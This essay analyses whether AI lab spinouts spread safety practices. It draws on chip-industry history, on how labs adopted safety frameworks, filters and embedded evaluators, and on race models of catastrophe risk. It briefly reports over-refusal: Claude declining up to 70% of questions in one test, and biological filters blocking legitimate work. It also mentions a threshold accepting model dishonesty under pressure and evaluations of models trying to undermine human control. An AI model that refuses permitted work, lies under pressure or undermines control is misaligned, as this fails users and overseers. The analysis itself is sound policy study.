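The Los Angeles Times' *2 Chemicals Linked to Miscarriages* reported that IBM warned its workers and other companies about two of the chemicals in October 1992. By the end of the year the association's members had promised to phase out the chemicals faster, and IBM set itself a deadline of 1995. A joint study had produced evidence that no company was likely to get alone, since few plants had enough pregnancies to distinguish a real hazard from chance. But IBM had been running toxicity studies on electronics chemicals since the 1950s and, as far as Lécuyer could tell, had not shared the results with the chip makers.

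Nobody knows how well the withdrawal worked. In *Occupational cancer and reproductive outcomes in the semiconductor industry*, Bailar and LaDou (2009) complain that the companies refused to repeat the studies after removing the chemicals. Meanwhile, production was moving to Asia. Simpson reports that in 2009 South Korean scientists tested ten samples of light-sensitive coating from Samsung and SK Hynix plants and found the most toxic of the glycol ethers in six. Samsung said it could not replicate the result. By 2015 new samples from both companies were clean, but one from a smaller chip maker was not. American firms had bought Korean memory chips throughout, and they could not have learned by testing the chips which chemicals the women who made them had handled.

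### What carries over to AI

Fairchild's spinouts mostly spread the hazards of chip making, because they copied a dangerous process to new sites faster than they developed ways to control it. There is little evidence that they were more careless than other chip makers. Safety practices spread later, through regulators, hired specialists, joint research and pressure from workers and residents.

None of the leading founders had left over safety, so this history cannot show whether people who leave for that reason would behave differently. It is better evidence of how spinouts behave by default. A lab founded over safety has a reason to hire safety staff on its first day, which Intel did not have, but it also needs a working product and faces the same pressure to put the product first.

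The solvent leaks support the worry that AI labs using similar methods may overlook the same risks. IBM had more money and knew more about toxic chemicals than any start-up, but its solvents still reached the groundwater.

Most of the chip industry's harms were local, and the industry survived them. Residents could sue, and companies could replace their tanks and try again. Even so, workers handled glycol ethers for decades before the industry acted. Some chip-making solvents did worldwide damage by depleting the ozone layer, and governments needed an international treaty to phase them out. An AI catastrophe might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

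Customers can push AI companies to compete on some kinds of safety, as they pushed chip makers to compete on reliability. A business can check whether a model makes things up or leaks its data, but it cannot easily check whether the lab would notice a dangerous ability during training. Most of the harm from missing one would also fall on other people. Chip makers' customers did almost nothing about risks of that kind.

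Sawicki's group shared its methods because its members did not see safety as a competitive advantage, whereas Anthropic's race to the top depends on rivals feeling pressure to compete on safety. Sharing was also easier for chip makers because explaining a better gas sensor revealed nothing about a company's next chip. An AI lab that explains how it draws out a model's most dangerous abilities may also teach its competitors how to make a more capable model.

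## How safety practices spread between AI companies

In the chip industry, safety practices spread mainly after regulators, workers or neighbours forced companies to act. Anthropic's founders hoped that competition could help spread safety practices in AI. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that other companies can use them, and its practices attract good researchers, whom rivals also want. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

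Amodei is describing how companies he does not run reacted, and he has a stake in the answer. Readers can partly check his account against dates and published policies.

### How a practice travels

The easiest way for a lab to spread a safety practice is to publish it. Anyone can then use the method, but publication gives rivals no incentive to do so.

Pressure from customers, recruits or the public can give companies a reason to adopt safety practices, but it does not always favour caution. Constantin reports that Amodei has complained about rivals sometimes citing Anthropic's strict biological safeguards, which can block legitimate work by biologists, in their sales pitches.

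People also carry practices with them when they change jobs. Jan Leike and John Schulman took their alignment research experience from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI hired someone from Anthropic to run its preparedness work, which includes its safety framework.

Labs can learn from each other through joint work or a shared adviser. The evaluator METR says on its website that it has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also writes sample safety frameworks and offers to help companies draft their own, according to its *Published company policies*.

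Only law can spread a safety practice to a company that doesn't want to adopt it. Legislators usually need an example to work from, so one company's voluntary practice can become a legal requirement for all of them.

### The first safety frameworks

The idea of a safety framework came largely from outside the labs. METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on September 26, 2023, a week after Anthropic published the first such policy. METR had been discussing the idea with several parties, and it credited Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, with much of the idea's content and design. It also thanked Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member who later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy.

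A framework of this kind is a set of conditional promises. METR thought a good one should state which dangerous abilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections the company needs, how it will test for danger, what it will do if its protections are inadequate, and how outsiders can tell whether it keeps its promises. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from copying the model. If it could not stop users, it would not deploy the model, even for its own staff, and if it could not stop thieves, it would stop building models with that ability until it could.

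METR hoped the idea would appeal both to people who feared AI and to people who thought those fears premature, because development would halt if tests found something alarming but could continue until then.

In announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of the first version. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight.

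| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of danger | AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories | Low, medium, high or critical, in four categories | "Critical capability levels" in four areas |
| When to test | At every fourfold rise in effective computing power, and every three months | At every twofold rise | At every sixfold rise, and every three months of further training |
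| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or deployment | No release above "medium" and no further development above "high" | Pause, or take other steps such as better tests |

All three companies timed their tests by effective computing power, which is the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. This shared measure suggests that the companies that wrote later had read the earlier policies. But OpenAI planned to test more often than Anthropic and added a category for dangerously persuasive models. Google planned to test less often and gave itself an alternative to pausing.

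A company may not follow its safety framework, even if the framework is well written. Anthropic admits in its history of its safety policy that, in the policy's first year, it finished one round of tests three days late and did not use some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities in other rounds. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Google gave the public access to an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model.

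### Seoul and Sacramento

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would assess severe risks and publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By early 2026, Anthropic and 11 other companies had such policies, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Nine of those 11 therefore published theirs after governments had set a date, most close to the deadline. One of the nine was the chip maker Nvidia, which sells to AI labs and has little reason to fear losing customers to Anthropic.

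The later frameworks varied more. METR (2025) found that Nvidia and the Canadian company Cohere considered risks in particular uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks, while xAI and the start-up Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores. A numerical limit is easy to check, but a company can set it wherever it likes. In August 2025, for example, xAI said it would accept a model that was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a test of lying under pressure.

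The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has criticised all the frontier labs, graded eight AI companies on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. The three companies with the oldest safety frameworks scored close together and well ahead of the rest, though none did well by the institute's standards.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, made the practice a legal duty when it took effect in January 2026. The law applies most fully to companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The law counts an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people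 or does over $1 billion in damage. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

Williams and Freund describe the company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules. Anthropic also lobbied for SB 53. Amodei writes, in the October 2026 post that Mowshowitz reprints, that the company had wanted a stronger bill than the one that passed. If Anthropic's example made the law easier to write, and Anthropic then helped to pass it, the law is one way a spinout's safety practices spread, even to rivals who feel no competitive pressure to adopt them.

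SB 53 lets each company choose its own danger levels and does not require anyone to pause. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic now addresses its legal obligations in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that this document is weaker than the voluntary policy and contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

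### Escape clauses

METR recognized in 2023 that its idea could backfire if careful companies slowed down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested an exception that would let a company keep building more capable models if it thought its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

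Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund show how the second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger levels without equivalent protection.

Other labs wrote similar exceptions. In February 2025 Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Two months later OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to make sure the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's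 clause drew more criticism than Anthropic's, although Anthropic's was six months older.

When each lab's safety promises depend on what its rivals do, one careless company can free all the others from theirs. Suppose a lab has four rivals, each with a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards in a given year. If those chances are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one rival does so, which would free the lab from its promises. Adding a fifth rival with the same 10% chance raises that to 41%. Adding one with only a 4% chance instead still raises it to 37%.

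Anthropic also narrowed its promises in smaller ways. In May 2025 it changed a footnote so that its next security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it announced that it had put that standard into effect.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that language and the implied promise to pause.

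Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could backfire, but it also gave practical reasons. Its tests had not produced the clear warnings it expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies with human participants took so long that newer models were available before the results were ready. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a danger level would persuade governments to act, but ambiguous results did not persuade them, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

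Some safeguards were also beyond any one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), add that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to announce that a model had reached a danger level. The announcement would have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause.

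Version 3 kept Anthropic's existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It moved stronger protection against theft by governments to its recommendations for the whole industry. In place of the promise to pause, Anthropic promised to publish nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost, which would make the race to the top apply to Anthropic too.

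The critics' main objection concerns trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. They had reason to take the promises seriously. In October 2023, *RSPs are pauses done right*, a post by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, had urged people who wanted a pause in AI development to support such policies instead. Karnofsky, defending version 3 in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was committing itself irrevocably.

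Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still saw a loss, because a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic believed the danger was serious, and a report in which the company admits to high risk while defending a launch will not cause the same alarm. They also worried that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would now weaken them without publishing more in return. They thought Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation if it believed only collective action could solve the problem.

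In November 2026 Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company had said in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it did so even though its old promise to pause was no longer in force. But that promise had covered training as well as release, and outsiders could have held Anthropic to it.

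### Written principles, biological safeguards and joint tests

Other practices spread more smoothly than the promise to pause. In December 2022 Anthropic described constitutional AI, a way of training a model on written principles. The model uses the principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers. It then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and these judgements replace many of the ratings that people would otherwise supply.

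Three months before Anthropic's paper, Google DeepMind trained a chatbot to follow 23 written rules, but it used people to judge whether the chatbot broke them. A year after the paper, Google's first report on Gemini cited constitutional AI as an inspiration for the model's training. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using the approach too, and OpenAI described training its models to reason about the text of its safety rules before answering. Publication was enough for the method to spread in this case because the method saves money. DeepSeek used it to improve its model's general answers, which were hard to check automatically, so Anthropic's safety technique also helped a competitor build a better product.

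Safeguards against biological misuse are harder to trace to one company. The main one is a filter, a second AI system that reads questions and answers and blocks those that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic published research on such filters early in 2025, and OpenAI put a biological monitor on two of its models that April. In May Anthropic switched on its own filters for Claude Opus 4, saying it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. OpenAI gave the same reason in July when it applied its strictest biological safeguards so far to a new product, though it had no proof of danger. Google took a similar precaution in August.

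The companies introduced their safeguards so close together that they must have prepared them in parallel. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were following frameworks that required them to act when a model reached a certain level of biological skill, and their models were reaching it at about the same time. So the frameworks probably affected what the labs built, even though Anthropic's filters did not cause OpenAI's. Filters are also limited as a safeguard for models that anyone can download, because users can run those models without the filter.

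In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results together. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could test the model itself. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models were more likely than its own to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

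Any two labs could have run these tests, whatever their origins. The tests took place while Anthropic and OpenAI were competing hard. That August, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. Several people at Anthropic had worked at OpenAI, which may have made the two labs' methods easier to compare, but this shared background did not make cooperation routine.

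### Evaluators inside the labs

The newest practice is to let independent evaluators work inside a lab. Evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such tests miss dangers that arise earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally. Other researchers made the same point years earlier.

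In September 2026 Amodei promised to give a team of evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. On September 12 Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On September 29 six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The one-page agreement called for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A run of safety failures had put the companies under pressure.

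By mid-October Anthropic had begun to give a METR team this access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto its conclusions. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its systems, though their access was narrower than the METR team's.

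| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Length | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Like an employee's | Limited to agreed questions about whether models try to undermine human control | Tests of how models behave after their main training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the details of the two shorter projects. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the projects but judged that they fell short of Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented them as a way of keeping the promise it made at the White House and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, made 17 days before that promise.

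Anthropic's arrangement has limits too. In its first report from inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk and say where Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. A rival reading the report would therefore learn little about the facts behind the conclusions. This loss of information is a direct result of competition, but Anthropic's decision is defensible because the same facts might have sped up every other developer.

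Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can take away any power METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. These objections are reasonable if the aim is to control Anthropic, but evaluators with no power over a company can still inform the public, as long as they can publish bad news.

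### How much of this was a race to the top?

The strategy's supporters and sceptics can both point to the same events, so it helps to ask what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What fits it best |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the top | Rivals act soon after Anthropic, without waiting for a government | Altman's pledge on outside evaluators |
| Government pressure | Companies act near official deadlines, whether or not they compete with Anthropic | Nine frameworks after Seoul |
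| Shared advisers | The advisers have the idea before any lab acts on it | Safety frameworks and embedded evaluators |
| Independent invention | Labs start at about the same time, without copying | Biological safeguards |

Several things could explain OpenAI's first framework. It came soon after Anthropic's, but METR had been discussing the idea with others, and British ministers had also taken it up. In October 2023, before hosting a summit, the British government published a list of best practices for "responsible capability scaling". The think tank IAPS, in *Responsible Scaling*, described this as the most detailed guidance then available from an authoritative source. OpenAI announced its preparedness team that October. Some lab would probably have published a framework by mid-2024 even without Anthropic, so Anthropic may have brought the practice forward by a few months.

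Those months may have mattered, since officials at Seoul could ask 16 companies to publish frameworks partly because three had already shown it was possible. It is easier for a government to require what a successful company already does, so Anthropic's example may have influenced rivals more through governments than through the labour market. Amodei seems to be relying on this route too, because his November essay proposes making outside evaluators and risk assessments compulsory.

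Amodei's story about job candidates is hard to test. Researchers could ask people who turned down offers what they told each company, then check whether those companies changed their practices. Without such a study, his account is evidence that managers at rival labs showed interest, but they may not have made any expensive changes.

Whether a practice spreads seems to depend more on how much it burdens companies than on who started it. Labs readily copied a training method that saved money. They also wrote safety frameworks, which require little until a model reaches a danger level, and then added exceptions as that point approached. Biological filters are an intermediate case, since they use some computing power and annoy some customers, yet the leading labs adopted them within months. Within days of Anthropic offering evaluators full access, OpenAI promised the same, but it delivered less.

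In the earlier example of a careful third lab, each of the two older labs had to cut its risk by about a fifth to offset the risk the newcomer added. Filters that reliably stop an amateur from making a biological weapon might achieve a cut that large for one kind of catastrophe. A framework reduces risk only through the safeguards or delays it leads to, and nobody has measured how many of those OpenAI or Google would have skipped if Anthropic had never published its policy.

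## What race models predict when a competitor is added

A new lab that persuades its rivals to adopt better safeguards may also make them hurry. Nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without that lab, so theorists study the pressure to hurry with race models. The models give different results on whether an extra competitor makes a catastrophe more likely, mostly because they assume different sources of danger and different gains for the winner.

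### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

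A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to every team. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. It ranges from 0, for teams that don't mind who wins, to 1, for teams that think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, the expected payoffs are *s* for the winner and (1 − *e*)*s* for each loser.

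Suppose that no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. All of them choose the same safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. So

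chance of disaster = 1 − μ/(*en*).

When μ and *e* both equal 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. A team with more rivals has less to lose by being reckless, because one of them would probably have succeeded otherwise.

The result depends on what the teams know. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with an enmity of 0.5. Full safety sets a team back by the whole gap between the best and worst possible teams when μ is 1, and by a fifth of that gap when μ is 5.

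| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own ability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams reduce the risk only if each team knows its own ability but not the others', and ability matters far more to winning than skimping on safety does. Under those conditions, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors.

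A spinout may raise enmity as well as the number of teams. Founders who think their old employer would misuse a working AI fear its success more than a stranger would, and Amodei objected to selling AGI to governments partly out of this kind of fear. If two teams know neither their own ability nor each other's, and μ is 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from zero to 50%. Firms could reduce enmity by agreeing to share the prize, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) showed by extending the model. If every team pledged half its winnings to causes it valued as highly as its own success, an enmity of 1 would have the same effect as an enmity of 0.5.

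Founders also know much about what their old employer can do, so a spinout increases what competitors know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found, however, that competitors who discover they are far apart compete less, while those who discover they are close cut corners on safety. By that reasoning, a spinout would do little harm while it was years behind its parent and more once it caught up.

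### When a third competitor might help

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, concluded that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes the race less reckless. In the model, each competitor chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a stronger product, but if anyone passes an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A competitor that is more careful than its most reckless rival lowers its own chance of winning without making a catastrophe less likely. In equilibrium, all competitors therefore choose equally loose restrictions, and the one that most wants to win determines how loose they are.

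A founder who hoped to lead by example would fail in this world, since the new lab would either copy the others or be careful to no effect. But its arrival could still help by changing the temptation to loosen restrictions further. Let *w* be the value the keenest lab puts on winning, as a multiple of what it would lose in a catastrophe. With *N* labs, the temptation is proportional to

(*N* − 1)*w* / [*N*(*N* + *w*)].

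If *w* is 0.1, going from two labs to three reduces this figure by about 10%, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a race with more competitors. If *w* is 10, adding the third lab raises it by 23%. The two effects balance when *w* is 1, so a third lab lowers the figure only if even the keenest lab fears a catastrophe more than it wants to win. Even then, the reduction is not guaranteed, since complete recklessness by every lab is always another equilibrium, because no single lab can make the others safer by holding back.

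In Polborn's model, all labs face the same hidden threshold. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lets the overlap between two firms' risks vary. Each firm can release its AI at once or spend a period testing it privately. Releasing first wins a larger share of the market, but only if the technology turns out to be safe. The more alike the two technologies are, the more likely both are safe if one is, so the more a firm gains by releasing before its rival. A spinout that uses its parent's methods fits the case of similar technologies well.

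Similar methods therefore mean that a new lab adds fewer accidents of its own, but they also give both labs more reason to rush. Choi and colleagues also found the opposite problem, in which each firm waits for the other to release first. This can happen when private testing is poor and a rival's release would reveal whether the technology is safe. In their model, firms can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, so this reasoning suits harms that an industry can survive.

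Some models assume that a reckless developer endangers only itself. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, developers who skip safety procedures save money and move faster, but they alone bear the risk. This assumption fits a scandal that ruins one company better than a catastrophe that harms many people.

### Splitting talent and money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic result than Polborn's paper from a year earlier. In its model, firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in disaster.

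When more firms share the pool, they devote more of it to speed. A firm with no rivals gains only an earlier arrival of AGI by hurrying, while a firm with nine equal rivals can also raise its chance of winning above 10%. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

The paper identifies a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. When more firms compete, AGI becomes so dangerous that a firm should expect to lose by achieving it, but the firms still race. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

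The effect of investment also depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI closer. With few firms, they also make it safer, because firms can afford both speed and safety, but past the critical number they make it more dangerous. A spinout that took the industry past that point would do lasting harm, because every later round of fundraising by any lab would add to the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues don't claim to know the critical number for real AI companies.

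They do find that one kind of newcomer can help. Under some conditions, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to behave more cautiously. The idea is that if a firm can convince its competitors that it will go slowly, they have less need to hurry.

A private spinout only partly meets those conditions. A government can fund a project that never leads the market, but a company has to keep raising money from investors who expect a return. A company can also change its promises more easily. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its implied promise to pause, and any rivals that had slowed down because of it would have regretted doing so. Anthropic's strategy also requires it to stay at the frontier, which is nearly the opposite of committing to go slowly. Safe Superintelligence is a better match because it has no products to rush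 out, although its investors presumably want it to succeed before OpenAI does.

The assumption of a fixed pool is also doubtful. It is reasonable for experienced researchers, since a spinout has to hire them away from other organizations, but much less so for money, since investors have put far more into AI as the number of labs has grown.

### Gan's condition for a racing lab

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) drops the fixed pool and gives each lab its own computing power. The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A larger share ends the period sooner but leaves less time to learn how to keep the models under control.

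Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, *H*, which is the sum of the risks in each month. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), which is about 11% in this case.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of labs | 3 |
| *r* | Discount rate, or what a lab loses by waiting a month for its reward | 0.25% a month |
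| *B* | What each lab is worth if everyone survives and it does not win the prize | The unit of value |
| Π | The extra prize for commercial leadership | 3*B* |
| κ | How much each month of head start improves a lab's odds of the prize | 0.075 |
| *V* | Value of a month, or how much cumulative hazard falls if the whole industry takes a month longer | Depends on the labs' speed |

To find out how fast a lab will go, compare what it loses and gains by finishing a month earlier than its equals.

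If each lab carries 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, a lab that speeds up by a month adds *V*/*N* to the danger, but it also receives its reward sooner, which is worth *r*.

A month's lead also raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 1/*N* by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². Without the lead, the lab's expected value is *B* + Π/*N*, so the better odds increase it by a fraction κ(*N* − 1)Π/[*N*(Π + *NB*)].

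The lab stops accelerating when the added hazard equals the two gains. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*).

A racing lab accepts a month of delay only if the delay would reduce the hazard by at least the amount on the right-hand side. For two labs, this threshold is 0.5 + 7.5 × 3/5 = 5.0% a month. For three it is 0.75 + 7.5 × 2 × 3/6, or about 8.3%, and for four it is 1 + 7.5 × 3 × 3/7, or about 10.6%. If a common rule set the same pace for every lab, no lab could win the prize by hurrying and the industry would take all of the danger into account, so the threshold would be *r*, or 0.25%.

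| | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would behave as the example assumed. The model's own contribution is to show how the figures change with the number of labs.

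The scenario is also pessimistic about risk. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%, though those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because the labs gain so little by waiting that they would go faster than the example assumes even with no prize to win.

### If every lab is a separate source of danger

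The calculation so far assumes that adding a lab splits the same total hazard among more labs, so three labs working at a given speed are together as dangerous as two. The increase from 53% to 75% therefore comes entirely from labs working faster, and doesn't include any added risk from having one more place where something could go wrong.

Gan also tries the opposite assumption, with each lab's hazard at a given speed fixed at a third of the original total. An extra lab then adds danger of its own, but a lab no longer pays less attention to its own hazard when the field grows. The hurdle becomes

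*V* = 3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)Π/(Π + *NB*).

This gives 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three labs, each one slows down slightly because its share of the final rewards is too small to justify much extra danger. The total risk still rises with each added lab across the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five. Interpolating between the published results puts it at roughly 56% for two labs and 83% for four, compared with 75% for three.

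This version separates the hazard a new lab adds itself from the hazard it adds by making other labs speed up. Two labs have a combined cumulative hazard of about 0.81. If a third joined and competed just as hard, but was so well run that it added no hazard of its own, the first two would speed up and their hazard would rise to about 0.92. The chance of a catastrophe would rise from 56% to about 60%.

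### How much better would everyone's practices have to be?

A careful lab may still be worth having if its practices spread. Under Gan's original assumption, going from two labs to three raises cumulative hazard from about 0.76 to 1.39. To cancel that rise, better practices would have to cut the hazard at all three labs by about 46%, compared with about a fifth in the earlier example, where the newcomer did not make anyone hurry.

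Even 46% is too low, because labs speed up when safety improves. A month of delay then prevents less harm, so a racing lab has less reason to accept it. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive cut the risk from 75% to 63% when labs kept to their old speed, but only to 66% once they sped up. By the same interpolation between Gan's cases, safety research would have to become about 1.5 times as productive to cancel the effect of the third lab if nobody sped up, and about 1.7 times as productive if labs did.

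Offsetting the third lab with more safety research would also be difficult. In the scenario, each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research. If all three raised that to 25%, the risk would fall to 53.6%, almost exactly what it was with two labs at 5%. A spinout would have to persuade the whole industry to devote five times as much computing power to safety just to make up for its own arrival.

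If another company would have become the third lab anyway, the careful lab adds no extra competition. Getting all three labs to spend 10% on safety instead of 5% would then be enough to lower the risk, from 75% to 67.5% in Gan's scenario.

### The Saviour's Trap

Founders who leave over safety usually expect their new lab to be safer than the one they left. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows how this belief can make them race harder. In its model, two players each decide whether to pay *I* to deploy an AI worth *W*. The first to deploy gets all of *W*. If the AI is out of control, both players lose *D*.

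When both players are equally safe, the size of the disaster, *D*, does not affect the contest between them. A player who waits suffers the same disaster if the rival's AI fails, so a larger disaster is no reason to let the rival go first. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect a loss.

Now suppose one player believes that its own AI would be safe with probability *q*, and its rival's with a lower probability *q′*. The advantage of going first becomes

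*qW* − *I* + *D*(*q* − *q′*).

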